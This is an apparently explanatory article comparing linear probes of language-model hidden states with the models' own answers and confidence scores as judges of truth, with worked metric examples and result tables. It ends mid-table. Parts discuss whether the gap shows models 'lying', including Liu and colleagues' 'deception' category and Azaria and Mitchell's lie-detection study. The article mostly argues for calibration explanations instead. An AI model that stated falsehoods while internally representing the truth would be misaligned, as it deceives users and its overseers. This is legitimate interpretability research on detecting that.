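# Why probes of hidden states often judge truth better than a language model's own answers, and whether combining the two does better

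## Two ways to ask a language model whether a statement is true

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes, for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary, the probability that this token comes next. Training on huge collections of text leaves a lot of factual information in the network, and researchers can use it to check a statement in two ways. They can *query* the model by giving it the statement and reading a verdict from its outputs. Or they can *probe* it by recording the numbers the network computes internally while processing the statement, then training a small separate classifier to predict from those numbers whether the statement is true.

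The two methods often disagree. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) compared them on two models and three sets of questions, and the probe did better every time, by margins ranging from under one percentage point to more than twenty. This seems odd, because the model computes its outputs from the same kind of internal numbers that the probe reads. Some researchers have taken the gap as a sign that models "lie". There are also more ordinary possible explanations, and weighing them requires knowing precisely what each method measures.

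Liu and colleagues illustrate the disagreement with the question "Is Sting a police officer?" The model gives a high probability to "yes", while a probe of its hidden states picks "no". The model's error may come from the name of Sting's band, the Police.

### From a question to a probability

The model first splits the question into tokens, here roughly one per word plus one for the question mark, and assigns each token a vector, which is a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, a component called attention brings in information from other positions in the text, and a second component processes each vector separately. Both add their results to the vector instead of replacing it, as *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) explains. The vector at one position after one layer is a **hidden state**. A model with 36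 layers computes 36 hidden states for each token, such as "Sting" or "officer".

A language model like GPT-2 makes its prediction at each position using only the tokens up to that position, according to the GPT-2 model card on Hugging Face. The hidden states at "Sting" therefore carry no information about "police officer", which comes later, and only those at the last position can draw on the whole question.

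That last position is where the answer comes from. The model takes the final layer's hidden state there and normalises it: in the account of *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (2026), this step divides the state by its scale and multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight. Call the result z. The model also stores one output vector u(v) for every token v, and the token's score, or **logit**, is the dot product of the two:

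logit(v) = u(v) · z

The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the results. Suppose "yes" has a logit of 5 and "no" a logit of 3. Then "yes" is e² ≈ 7.4 times as probable as "no", whatever the other tokens' logits are. If we count only these two tokens, "yes" has a probability of 88% and "no" 12%.

### Three kinds of query

The simplest query is the **answer probability**, the probability that the model gives to an answer a after a question q. If the answer has several tokens, the probabilities multiply:

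p(a | q) = p(a₁ | q) × p(a₂ | q, a₁) × … × p(aₙ | q, a₁, …, aₙ₋₁)

For true-or-false questions, Liu and colleagues kept only the probabilities of "true" and "false" and rescaled them to sum to one. For multiple-choice questions, the standard baseline when the model gets no worked examples is to score each option by the log of the product of its token probabilities, according to *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026). A known weakness of this measure is that a correct answer can score low merely because it can be phrased in many ways. For example, "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" are equally good answers to the same question, but the probability is split between them.

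**P(True)** gets round this. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, introduced it as a second question about a proposed answer. The prompt repeats the original question, adds the proposed answer, offers the options "(A) True" and "(B) False", and breaks off just where the model has to name one of them. The score is the probability of the first option, here rescaled over the two:

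P(True) = p(A) / (p(A) + p(B))

The proposed answer can come from a person or from the model itself. Kadavath and colleagues expected a model to have more trouble judging its own answers, since it tends to rate them as plausible, and their measurements confirmed this.

The third kind is **stated confidence**, which the model writes as part of its reply. *ConfTuner* (2025) stresses that this output is a sequence of tokens, such as "Confidence: 80%", and not a probability that the network computed. The model produces "80" by the same next-token process as any other word, so it need not match the probability the model gave to the answer. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) therefore treats the two as separate signals and scores both on the same answers.

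### The probe

A linear **probe** takes one hidden state h and computes

p(correct | h) = sigmoid(w · h + b)

where w is a vector as long as h, b is a single number, and the sigmoid function squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The language model stays frozen. Only w and b change in training, which makes the probe tiny by comparison.

The training material consists of questions with answers labelled correct or incorrect. Liu and colleagues ran each question and a candidate answer through the model together, took the last token's hidden state in the last layer, and fitted w and b by logistic regression, a standard method that chooses values giving the true labels high probability. To choose between two answers to one question, they scored both and rescaled the scores to sum to one. They then measured accuracy on questions outside the training set. This is essential because a classifier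 with thousands of adjustable numbers can fit a modest training set by accident.

Researchers differ in which hidden state they read. *LUMOS* (2026) describes a common method, which is to train one probe per layer on the last token of the question plus answer and keep the layer that does best on a separate development set. In *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, Mrykhin and Malykh (2026) took the same approach with trivia questions, using 10,000 examples for training, 1,000 for choosing the layer and 17,944 for the final test. Their best layers tended to lie between the middle and the end of the network, around layer 25 of 36 in one model.

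The choice of token can matter more than the choice of layer. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) let models answer freely and then probed different positions. The signal was strongest at the exact answer, such as "Hartford" in "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city". For one seven-billion-parameter model on trivia questions, a probe scored 0.76 at the end of the question, 0.85 at the exact answer and 0.71 at the end of the reply, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A probe may therefore perform poorly only because it was applied to the wrong token.

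### The query as a fixed linear reading

The query looks like a different kind of object from the probe, but for a one-word answer it has almost the same form. Take a prompt that the model should complete with "true" or "false". Both probabilities share the softmax total as their denominator, so it cancels when one divides them, and the logarithm of the ratio (the log-odds) is simply the difference between the logits:

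log [p(true) / p(false)] = u(true) · z − u(false) · z = (u(true) − u(false)) · z

Rescaled over the two words, the probability of "true" is then

p(true) = sigmoid((u(true) − u(false)) · z)

This is a linear probe on the normalised final state, with w equal to the difference between two output vectors. The constant b can also have a counterpart. In models such as GPT-2, the normalisation adds a fixed vector, and *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) shows that this gives each token's logit a part that does not depend on the input. *All or None* (2024) states formally that, for yes/no questions, a linear probe can compute the model's answer distribution, restricted to the two options, directly from the final state.

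The two methods differ in where the direction comes from. The probe's direction, w, is learned from labels for the task. The query's direction comes from the model's own weights, which were trained to predict text in general, and it isn't adjusted to the questions at hand.

Changing only the output vectors, which turn a hidden state into logits, can reverse a model's answer. In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) saved one hidden state from early in the training of a small model, Pythia-1B, after the words "The keys to the cabinet". The state favours "is" with the output vectors from that stage of training, but "are" with those of the finished model.

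Training a probe on the normalised final state, at the position where the model answers, therefore selects from a set of directions that includes the one the query uses. With unlimited labels from the right distribution, the probe would do at least as well as the query, but it can do worse when it is trained on a few hundred labels or tested on questions unlike its training set.

The equivalence is narrower than it may seem, though, and most published comparisons fall outside it. For answers of several tokens, the log-probability is a sum over steps,

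log p(a | q) = Σₜ [u(aₜ) · zₜ − log Zₜ]

where Zₜ is the softmax total at step t. Each step has its own state zₜ. Two competing answers share the first state, so the first Z cancels, but once their tokens diverge the later totals differ and no longer drop out. No single vector applied to a single state gives the result. P(True) restores the simple form by turning a verdict on a long answer into a choice between two labels.

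The query and the probe of Liu and colleagues also read the model's state at different positions. The query reads it at the end of the question, before any answer, while the probe reads it after the candidate answer, when the model has done further computation. So even on true-or-false questions, the two did not read the same vector. Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Causal Tongue-Tie*, removed this difference by taking both readings at the last token of the prompt, though their probe could still use an earlier layer than the output does. One can also apply the output vectors to an earlier layer, a technique called the logit lens, but *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) warns that the results can be unreliable because intermediate layers may arrange their information differently from the last one.

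### Measuring which reading is better

Comparisons between probes and queries use several measures, and a method can do better on one and worse on another. In an invented example, two detectors each give a probability that a proposed answer is correct for six answers, three correct and three wrong.

| Answer | In fact | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | correct | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 2 | correct | 0.90 | 0.80 |
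| 3 | wrong | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| 4 | correct | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 5 | wrong | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 6 | wrong | 0.20 | 0.10 |

**Accuracy** is the share of answers a detector classifies correctly when every score above 0.5 counts as "correct". Detector A is wrong on answers 3 and 5, so its accuracy is 4 out of 6, or 67%. Detector B is wrong only on answer 3, so its accuracy is 83%.

**AUROC** measures how well a detector ranks answers, without using a threshold. It is the chance that a random correct answer scores above a random wrong one, with ties counting half. Here, answers 1 and 2 score above all three wrong answers and answer 4 scores above two of them, so the correct answer scores higher in 8 of the 9 pairs, giving an AUROC of 0.89. Both detectors have the same AUROC because they rank the answers identically. *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability* (2026) proves that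 no strictly increasing rescaling of the scores changes AUROC.

**Calibration** is how closely a detector's confidence scores match the share of answers that are correct. If a detector is well calibrated, 70% of the answers it rates at 70% are correct. Expected calibration error, or **ECE**, is the average gap between a group's average confidence and its share of correct answers, with predictions grouped by confidence and groups weighted by size. Splitting the scores at 0.5 gives two groups. Detector A's upper group has five answers with an average confidence of 0.82, of which 60% are correct, a gap of 0.22. Its lower group has one wrong answer at 0.20, a gap of 0.20. The ECE is about 0.22. Detector B's upper group has an average confidence of 0.75 and is 75% correct, so its gap is zero. The two wrong answers in its lower group bring its ECE to 0.05.

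Detector B ranks the answers in the same order as detector A and adds no new information, but its probabilities are better. Its accuracy is 17 points higher because answer 5 moves to the other side of the threshold. Not every recalibration has this effect. Dividing the log-odds by a positive constant moves probabilities towards or away from 50%, but never across it.

A well-calibrated detector isn't necessarily useful either. One that gave all six answers 0.5 would have an ECE of zero but an AUROC of 0.5, no better than guessing. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) notes that probes can likewise be well calibrated without separating right from wrong, or separate them while being poorly calibrated. ECE also depends on how predictions are grouped. Kadavath and colleagues used ten groups with equal numbers of predictions, while *Same Answer, Different Confidence* uses ten equal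 slices of the confidence scale, so their values are not directly comparable.

Studies also differ in the task they score. Liu and colleagues report accuracy at choosing between two given answers, while Orgad and colleagues report AUROC at detecting whether the model's own generated answer is wrong.

### Decoding is not use

A probe with high accuracy shows that correctness can be decoded from the hidden state, but not that the model uses that information when it answers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, lists several reasons for this gap. The probe may have learned something that merely correlates with correctness in the training data. Later layers may not use the property at all. And a sufficiently flexible probe can find patterns in noise. This is one reason to prefer linear probes and to train a control probe on shuffled labels, as Ding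 and Zhang did.

The query has no such gap, because its direction determines the output by construction. A probe's direction may not affect the output, so researchers have to test it by changing the hidden state and seeing whether the answer changes. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues argue in *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) that inspecting the probe's weights cannot replace this test. When Ding and Zhang altered hidden states along a direction that distinguished pairs of cause-and-effect questions with opposite answers, the accuracy of the model's yes/no answers changed by at most 0.025, no more than noise. But when they replaced the entire state with one from a matched question, they corrected 57% of the 42 answers that the model had got wrong. A probe's failure is not conclusive either, as Liu and colleagues point out, because the model may use information that this probe cannot read.

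## How far probes beat queries in direct comparisons

The size of the gap depends heavily on how researchers set up the query and the probe. They may query the model with one prompt or a dozen, and may adjust its probabilities afterwards. They may train the probe with or without labels, and the token it reads may be a good or bad choice.

### Early claims

An early comparison, by Burns, Ye and colleagues in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), used a probe that trains without labels. Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), turns each question into two statements, one answering "Yes" and one answering "No". Exactly one of them is true. The researchers recorded the hidden state at the end of each statement. They then subtracted the average "Yes" state from the first and the average "No" state from the second, so that the probe could not simply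 detect which word came last. Finally they fitted a linear probe p to make this quantity small, averaged over all questions:

[p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + min(p(yes), p(no))²

The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to one. A probe that always returned 0.5 would make this term zero, so the second term pushes one of the two probabilities towards zero. With p(yes) = 0.9 and p(no) = 0.2, the two terms add up to 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while two probabilities of 0.5 give 0.25. The formula doesn't determine which side means "true", so in the evaluation Burns and colleagues used whichever assignment gave the higher accuracy, which is the only point where CCS benefits from labels.

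The researchers tested six models on ten datasets, including film reviews, news topics, story endings and yes/no questions. Each dataset had about nine prompts, and the reported accuracies are averages over all of them. The query picked the answer with the higher log-probability. A recalibrated version set the threshold so that half of the predictions fell on each side, which suited the data because the researchers had balanced the labels. As an upper bound for comparison, they also trained an ordinary probe with labels.

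| Model | Query | Recalibrated query | CCS | Probe with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 60.1 | 64.3 | 62.1 | 79.8 |
| DeBERTa | 68.6 | 76.3 | 78.5 | 86.1 |
| GPT-J | 53.2 | 56.0 | 61.7 | 78.1 |
| T5 | 55.4 | 58.8 | 71.5 | 84.6 |
| UnifiedQA | 76.8 | 80.4 | 82.1 | 89.8 |
| Mean of these five | 62.8 | 67.2 | 71.2 | 83.7 |
| T0 | 87.9 | 90.5 | 77.6 | 90.5 |

The paper's main result is that CCS beats the recalibrated query by four points. The probe trained with labels beats it by 16.5 points, so most of a linear probe's advantage here depends on having labels. Moving a single threshold improved the query by 4.4 points, which is more than CCS added beyond that.

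Burns and colleagues left T0 out of their averages because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets. On this model, which had already learned these tasks, the recalibrated query does exactly as well as the probe trained with labels, and CCS scores 13 points lower than both.

The recalibrated query was also more sensitive to the choice of prompt. Across prompts for the same dataset, its accuracy had an average standard deviation of 6.1 points, against 3.2 for CCS and 2.4 for the probe with labels. A comparison that uses one prompt can therefore miss the query's typical accuracy by several points in either direction. Burns and colleagues also put wrongly answered questions before the real one. In UnifiedQA, this lowered the recalibrated query's accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS stayed at about 83%. But it had little effect on most of the other models, so it's weak evidence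 for a general difference between the two methods.

Later papers often cite Kadavath and colleagues for the claim that a model's internal states carry signs of its errors. Besides P(True), they introduced P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer to a question. They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question, added a new output to the model, and trained it to predict the share of correct answers. On held-out trivia questions, the 52-billion-parameter version reached an AUROC of 0.864.

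This number is weak evidence about probes in the sense used here, because Kadavath and colleagues retrained the entire model along with the new output. The result shows what a large network can learn about its own errors rather than what a small classifier can read from a frozen network. P(IK) also scores a question before there is any answer, which makes it hard to compare with P(True). The researchers tested the P(True) prompt with no examples, with twenty examples, and with other sampled answers shown alongside. They relied on the examples to improve calibration and found that the examples improved AUROC much less.

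Kadavath and colleagues also checked whether P(IK) measures what a particular model knows or just how hard the question is. They compared two models of the same size, A and B, trained on different text. A's average P(IK) was 0.46 on questions that only A answered correctly and 0.41 on questions that only B answered correctly. The difference is in the expected direction but small, so much of the score probably reflects difficulty the models share.

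Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, kept the language model frozen. Their classifier was a small neural network with three layers of 256, 128 and 64 units, not a linear probe. According to *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025), they used two models, OPT-6.7b and Llama 2-7b, and trained a separate classifier on each of five layers between the middle and the end of the network. They trained each classifier on true and false statements about five topics and tested it on a sixth, which guards against a classifier that has only learned which facts about a particular topic, such as cities, are true.

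In the first version of Azaria and Mitchell's paper, the probe was 60% to 80% accurate on topics it had not been trained on. Prompting the model with a few worked examples gave at most 56%, little better than the 50% or so expected from guessing on a balanced set of true and false statements. The gap could reflect unusually informative hidden states or unusually poor prompts.

### GPT-2 and GPT-J on three sets of questions

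Liu and colleagues set out to explain the gap, and their comparison is simple enough to show where it comes from. They used GPT2-XL and the larger GPT-J, with three datasets:

- BoolQ has yes/no questions on general topics, taken from real search queries.
- SciQ has multiple-choice science exam questions. Liu and colleagues kept the correct answer and one wrong answer for each.
- CREAK has factual claims, some true and some false, written by crowdworkers.

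The final-layer probe was trained on each dataset's training examples. Using other layers or other ways of combining the tokens' states made no substantial difference. For the query, the model chose between "true" and "false" on BoolQ and CREAK, and between the two answers on SciQ. Each experiment used one prompt template, and the query's probabilities were not recalibrated before the comparison.

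| Dataset | Model | Query | Probe | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | GPT2-XL | 61.8 | 62.9 | 1.1 |
| BoolQ | GPT-J | 61.8 | 62.5 | 0.7 |
| SciQ | GPT2-XL | 76.1 | 78.8 | 2.7 |
| SciQ | GPT-J | 84.1 | 88.6 | 4.5 |
| CREAK | GPT2-XL | 51.1 | 63.5 | 12.4 |
| CREAK | GPT-J | 50.4 | 71.0 | 20.6 |

The probe beats the query in all six comparisons, but the gaps on BoolQ are small enough to be noise. The table gives no error margins, but an accuracy of 62% on 3,000 questions has a standard error of about 0.9 points.

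On CREAK, the query's accuracy is close to chance. Querying GPT-J, the larger model, works no better than querying the smaller one, even though GPT-J's probe scores 7.5 points higher. GPT-J's hidden states therefore clearly contain usable information that this query doesn't bring out. It is less clear whether another query would. Liu and colleagues tried some other formats and saw no striking change, but they still think it likely that better prompts exist, especially for CREAK. The 20.6-point gap is therefore best read as the difference between a trained probe and one particular prompt.

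SciQ is the most informative of the three datasets because the query works well on it and the probe still does better. With GPT-J, the probe cuts the share of wrong choices by more than a quarter, from 15.9% to 11.4%. The format may explain part of this gap, because the query's probabilities for the two answers also depend on how the answers are worded.

### Detecting errors in free answers

Choosing between two given answers is an unusual task for a language model. Orgad and colleagues compared probes and queries on replies that the models had written freely. The models were Mistral-7b and Llama3-8b, each in a base version and a version trained to follow instructions. The ten datasets include trivia, questions that require combining several facts, mathematics, film reviews and pronoun interpretation. The researchers labelled each reply by comparing it with a reference answer and left out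 refusals.

One family of queries used the average or minimum logit of the reply's tokens as a confidence score. Another was P(True), with the single prompt from Kadavath and colleagues. The scores were not recalibrated, but rescaling them without changing their order would not have affected AUROC, the measure used.

The table gives AUROC for the two instruction-trained models on three datasets. "Exact answer" means the method used only the tokens that contain the answer.

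| Method | Mistral, TriviaQA | Mistral, Winobias | Mistral, Math | Llama, TriviaQA | Llama, Winobias | Llama, Math |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest logit, whole reply | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| Lowest logit, exact answer | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.89 |
| P(True), standard | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| P(True), exact answer | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
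| Probe, last token | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Probe, exact answer | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

The probe at the exact answer scores highest in every column. On trivia, its lead over the best query is 0.10 for Mistral and 0.04 for Llama. On Winobias, which tests whether gender stereotypes mislead a model about whom a pronoun refers to, the lead is at least 0.30 for both models. The table's error margins are all below 0.03, so only the narrower leads, such as Llama's 0.06 in mathematics, are close to them.

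Winobias also produces scores below 0.5. An AUROC of 0.40 means P(True) tends to rate Mistral's wrong answers above its correct ones. Reversing the ranking would give 0.60. A probe doesn't normally have this problem on the kind of data it was trained on, because its training labels determine which answers should score higher.

### Why the right token helps queries too

Reading the exact answer also improved most of the queries. For Mistral on trivia, the lowest-logit score rose from 0.63 to 0.75 and P(True) from 0.66 to 0.74.

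Suppose a model writes a ten-token reply that names Hartford and calls it "an iconic city". Every token has a log-probability of −0.1 except "iconic", which has −3 because many other adjectives would have fitted. The average is −0.39. In another ten-token reply, the city's name has a log-probability of −1.6 and the other nine tokens have −0.1, so the average is −0.25. The average ranks the second reply higher, even though its city is the less certain answer. The minimum does too, since −1.6 is higher than −3. Comparing only the log-probabilities of the city names, −0.1 and −1.6, ranks the replies correctly.

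P(True) doesn't combine the probabilities of the reply's tokens, so this explanation doesn't apply to it. Its gain may come from the model judging a short, definite claim instead of a longer passage.

The improvement isn't universal, since the exact-answer versions of both queries did worse for Mistral on Winobias. Using the exact answer also requires an extra step to find it inside the reply, for which Orgad and colleagues used a language model with a few worked examples.

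Whether the probe or the query does better can depend on which token the probe reads. A probe on the last token does worse than a logit score on the exact answer for Mistral on trivia (0.71 against 0.75) and for Llama on mathematics (0.82 against 0.89). Moving the probe to the exact answer reverses both results. A fair comparison therefore has to use the exact answer's location for both methods or for neither.

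### Newer and larger models

Linear probes don't always work better on larger models. Mrykhin and Malykh measured the probes' AUROC on Qwen3 models with 0.6, 8 and 32 billion parameters. On trivia, the probes scored 0.77, 0.76 and 0.76. On school mathematics, the score fell from 0.82 to 0.70 as the models grew, although each probe judged its own model's answers, so the task changed too. On medical exam questions, the score rose from 0.51, about chance level, to 0.74.

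These probes weren't at the limit of what the models contained. The researchers inserted a few trainable vectors into the input, in effect a prompt made of numbers instead of words, and trained them together with the probe. The language model's own weights stayed frozen. For the largest model, this raised the score from 0.76 to 0.87 on trivia and from 0.74 to 0.84 on medical questions. A probe's result can thus depend on the prompt just as a query's can, and a gap between the two may understate what either could reach. (Their own P(True) baseline asked once per answer, with a single prompt.)

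The results differ when the queries get some help from labels. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared a linear probe with stated confidence and P(True) on three models from 2025: Olmo-3-7B, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. Each method had to predict how often the model would solve a question, rather than whether a given answer was correct. The researchers estimated that rate from 100 sampled answers. Both queries gave the model only the question, and P(True) was the probability of "Yes" when the prompt asked whether the model could answer it. Each query in the main comparison used one prompt.

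The measure was the **Brier score**, the average squared difference between the predicted and actual success rates, so lower is better. If a method predicts 90% for a question that the model solves 60% of the time, that question contributes 0.3² = 0.09. Unlike AUROC, the Brier score penalises poor calibration, so Yang and colleagues reported results for each query before and after isotonic regression, which uses training labels to map the query's scores to better probabilities without reversing the order of any two. The query therefore gets some use of the labels, but much less than a probe, which can use them to choose a whole new direction in the hidden state.

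The table shows three of their seven datasets: trivia, competition mathematics and the difficult science questions of GPQA.

| Model | Dataset | Stated confidence | Recalibrated | P(True) | Recalibrated | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | TriviaQA | 0.272 | 0.184 | 0.170 | 0.167 | 0.110 |
| Olmo-3-7B | MATH | 0.063 | 0.050 | 0.139 | 0.052 | 0.037 |
| Olmo-3-7B | GPQA | 0.267 | 0.121 | 0.152 | 0.122 | 0.107 |
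| Qwen3-8B | TriviaQA | 0.246 | 0.166 | 0.325 | 0.148 | 0.116 |
| Qwen3-8B | MATH | 0.098 | 0.082 | 0.112 | 0.074 | 0.047 |
| Qwen3-8B | GPQA | 0.272 | 0.135 | 0.342 | 0.124 | 0.157 |
| gpt-oss-20b | TriviaQA | 0.120 | 0.081 | 0.244 | 0.142 | 0.103 |
| gpt-oss-20b | MATH | 0.019 | 0.022 | 0.022 | 0.020 | 0.022 |
| gpt-oss-20b | GPQA | 0.107 | 0.090 | 0.193 | 0.118 | 0.146 |

Across all seven datasets and three models, the probe beats both unadjusted queries in 16 of 21 cases, but it beats the better of the two recalibrated queries in only 12. The benefit of recalibration varies a lot. It cuts the error of Olmo's stated confidence from 0.274 to 0.014 on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, where the probe's error is 0.013. On TriviaQA, it closes only about half of the gap with the probe.

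The results vary even more by model than by dataset. With Olmo, the probe wins on all seven datasets whether or not the queries are recalibrated. With Qwen3, it wins on five after recalibration. With gpt-oss-20b, it doesn't win on any, and stated confidence beats the probe on five of the seven even without recalibration.

One possible reason is that the methods use different amounts of computation. The probe reads hidden states at the end of the question, which takes less computation than generating one token. Stated confidence requires a written reply, and a model that reasons in writing can work on the question before it gives a number. A probe that read the states after the reasoning might be as accurate, but Yang and colleagues wanted a prediction that took little computation and could be made before the model starts to answer. The probe remains attractive for that purpose even where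 it is less accurate.

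## Kinds of disagreement and the role of calibration

A probe can beat a query by overturning confident mistakes, or merely by leaning the right way on questions where neither method is sure. Accuracy counts both the same. Liu and colleagues therefore looked at how confident each method was on every question. They took the probability that the query gave to the correct answer and the probability that the probe gave to it, and divided each into a low, a middle and a high range. This makes a grid of nine cells:

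| | Query confidently wrong | Query unsure | Query confidently right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Probe confidently right** | "Deception" | Heterogeneity | Agreement |
| **Probe unsure** | Confabulation | Agreement | Heterogeneity |
| **Probe confidently wrong** | Agreement | Probe confabulation | Probe error |

**Confabulation** means that the query is confidently wrong while the probe is uncertain. Suppose the query gives "yes" 95% on whether Sting is a police officer and the probe gives "no" 52%. The probe counts as right because its probability for "no" is slightly above 50%. If the probe instead gives "no" 95%, both methods are confident but disagree, and the question falls into the **"deception"** cell. **Heterogeneity** covers questions where one method is confidently right and the other is uncertain. Over a whole dataset, it means that each method does better on different inputs, so combining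 them is worthwhile.

The difference in accuracy between a probe and a model's own answers doesn't show how often only one of them is right. Suppose a model answers 70% of questions correctly and a probe gets 75%. The gap could come from 15% of questions that only the probe gets right and 10% that only the model answers correctly, in which case each method avoids many of the other's mistakes. In a talk on the work of Liu and colleagues, Stephen Casper described the tempting mistake of concluding from such a gap that the model contains the truth but outputs something false on about 5% of the questions.

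### What the grid looks like on real questions

On BoolQ and SciQ, Liu and colleagues found few confident contradictions. In most disagreements, the probe or the query had low confidence, so the disagreements were mainly confabulation and heterogeneity. The two models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, had similar patterns on each dataset. Retraining the probes on fewer coordinates of the hidden state barely changed these patterns unless the researchers removed almost all the coordinates.

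Liu and colleagues also report that on both datasets, only the query was right nearly as often as only the probe was. This somewhat overstates the query's share on SciQ. GPT-J's probe was wrong on 11.4% of the SciQ questions, so the query can't have been the only correct method on more than 11.4%. Since the probe's accuracy was 4.5 points higher, it must have been the only correct method at least 1.4 times as often as the query was.

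CREAK, the set of true and false claims on which GPT-J's probe led by more than 20 points, is the only dataset with many "deception" cases. But it also has many probe errors, where the probe is confidently wrong and the query is right. If the probe were uncovering what the model "really" holds true, these errors would need a separate explanation.

In cases of confabulation, where the query is confident and the probe is unsure, the probe does better only if the query's confident answers are worse than the probe's near-guesses. This can happen, for example, when the query is strongly biased towards one word. On a two-way choice, an unsure probe still has to pick a side and will be right about half the time. If the query gets 120 of 200 such questions right and the probe gets 100, the probe falls 20 correct answers behind.

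### Does better calibration explain the gap?

Liu and colleagues concluded that better calibration largely explains the probe's success. For GPT-J, the probe was well calibrated on SciQ, BoolQ and CREAK, while the query was reasonably calibrated on SciQ and poorly calibrated on the other two. In his talk, Casper attributed the difference to training, since the probe learns from many labelled examples of the task and the query uses none.

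However, the probe's lead in accuracy was not consistently larger where the query was worse calibrated. The probe led by 4.5 points on SciQ, where GPT-J's query was reasonably calibrated, but by only 0.7 points on BoolQ, where the query was poorly calibrated. Of the three datasets, only CREAK had both a poorly calibrated query and a large gap.

A query can be poorly calibrated and still classify claims accurately with the right cut-off. Suppose half the claims in a set are true, and query A gives "true" a probability of 0.70 for every true claim and 0.60 for every false one. With the usual cut-off of 0.5, it classifies every claim as true and is 50% accurate. But every true claim scores above every false one, so its AUROC is 1, and moving the cut-off to 0.65 makes it 100% accurate.

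Query B also gives only the scores 0.70 and 0.60, but it gives 0.70 to a random half of the true claims and a random half of the false ones. It too is 50% accurate at a cut-off of 0.5. Its AUROC is 0.5, so no cut-off will improve its accuracy.

| | Accuracy, cut-off 0.5 | Accuracy, best cut-off | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query A | 50% | 100% | 1.0 | 0.45 |
| Query B | 50% | 50% | 0.5 | 0.15 |

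Query A has a **threshold error** because its scores separate true from false, but the cut-off is in the wrong place. Query B has **missing information**. Query A is also worse calibrated than Query B. Its answers at 0.70 are always right (a gap of 0.30) and its answers at 0.60 are always wrong (a gap of 0.60), so the average gap is 0.45. A query's problem therefore can't be identified from poor ECE or poor accuracy.

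AUROC distinguishes missing information from a badly placed cut-off better than accuracy does, because moving the cut-off can't change it. If a probe has a higher AUROC than a query on the same answers, the probe's scores must contain information about how to rank those answers that the query's scores lack. A higher accuracy could come from either problem. Even when AUROC shows that information is missing, it is missing only from the score obtained with one prompt, and another prompt might bring it out.

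Pooling claims from different subjects can lower a query's AUROC even when the query separates true from false claims perfectly within each subject. Suppose it gives true and false claims scores of 0.70 and 0.60 in history, but 0.50 and 0.40 in science. Its AUROC is 1 within each subject but 0.75 when the subjects are pooled, because true claims in science (0.50) score below false claims in history (0.60). The lower AUROC could be mistaken for missing information, but the query only needs a separate cut-off for each subject. A probe trained on both subjects can learn to correct for the subject, so part of its lead in a pooled comparison may come from this correction.

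### How much a new cut-off recovers

Burns and colleagues tested the threshold explanation by moving the query's cut-off so that half of its answers fell on each side. On average over five models, this closed about a fifth of the gap between the query and a probe trained with labels (4.4 of 20.9 points). The share varied from 11% for GPT-J to 44% for DeBERTa. Threshold errors therefore explained some of the gap, but most of it remained. Orgad and colleagues' probes also led by at least 0.30 in AUROC on the pronoun questions, and no single cut-off could produce or remove such a lead.

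Liu and colleagues didn't move the query's cut-off, so it isn't known how much of the gap on CREAK a better one would close. But a threshold error could explain the odd pattern there. A more extreme version of query A might give "true" a probability of 0.95 for true claims and 0.90 for false ones. It would then count as confidently right about every true claim and confidently wrong about every false one. If a good probe is confidently right about most of the false claims, those claims land in the "deception" cell. Any true claims it is confidently wrong about land in the "probe error" cell. A biased query and an imperfect probe can therefore produce many cases of both kinds, even if the query's scores separate true from false perfectly. GPT-J's accuracy of 50.4% on CREAK fits such a bias, but it would also fit a query that carries no information.

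### Recalibrating the outputs

A more flexible correction than moving the cut-off is **Platt scaling**, which turns a raw score s into a probability with the formula

p(correct) = sigmoid(a · s + b)

Logistic regression fits a and b to labelled examples. The formula is the same as a linear probe's, but with one input instead of thousands. Changing b shifts all the scores and so moves the cut-off, while changing a spreads them out or squeezes them together. For query A, we can use the log-odds as s. These are 0.85 for true claims and 0.41 for false ones, so setting a = 10 and b = −6.3 gives true claims a probability of about 0.90 and false claims about 0.10. As long as a is positive, the order of the scores stays the same and so does the AUROC, so Platt scaling can repair query A but not query B.

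Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, applied it to both probes and output signals. They wanted to decide when to trust a model's answer and when to prefer a human's, which requires a good estimate of how likely the model is to be right. Their two probes, one linear and one a small neural network, read the middle layer of Qwen3.5-9B at the last token of the answer. The output signals included the model's stated confidence, the frequency of its answer among repeated samples, and the entropy of those samples, which measures how much the answers vary.

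| Signal | ECE, raw | ECE, scaled | Brier score, raw | Brier score, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.141 | 0.072 | 0.198 | 0.184 |
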